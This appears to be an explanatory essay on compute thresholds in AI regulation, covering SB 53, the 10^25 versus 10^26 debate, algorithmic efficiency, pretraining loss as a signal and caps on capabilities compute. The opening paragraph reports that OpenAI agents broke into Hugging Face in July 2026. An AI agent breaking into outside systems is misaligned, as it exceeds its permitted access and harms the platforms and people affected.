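In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, used alone, could miss highly capable models, such as the frontier Claude models that had stayed below it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said relying on this threshold had left that incident outside the scope of regulation.

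Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described its threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't disclose which new algorithms its models used or how much each contributed, so outsiders can't check how fast the threshold is becoming outdated.

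David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The comparison with 10²⁷ is weak, since some frontier Claude models used less than a tenth of that. Sacks's worry about small companies is more convincing, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $19 million at the prices used earlier, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this worry by covering only large developers.

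Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about 15 months. Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute for each answer, which a regulator who counts only training operations would miss. GATE assumes that, within limits, using ten to a hundred times more compute for answering can replace a tenfold increase in training.

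Abandoning compute thresholds would still discard useful information. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with little compute can be dangerous and some trained with a lot are fairly harmless. But more compute usually means more capability. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, then tests to decide which rules should apply. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, so a regulator would need some way to choose among them.

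Pretraining loss could serve as another signal. Kaplan recounts a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits for loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was a better guide than compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains. However, it doesn't reflect anything that models such as OpenAI's o1 learn from reinforcement learning.

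Better algorithms could make international agreements to limit AI harder to enforce. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, and that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If better algorithms let small clusters train such a model, inspectors would have far more sites to find.

Counting a company's total compute instead of its largest training run would close part of the gap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how much compute they use for customers, safety work and capabilities research, and that independent auditors check the figures. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.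 The delay depends on how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments, and would be shorter if σ is close to 1.
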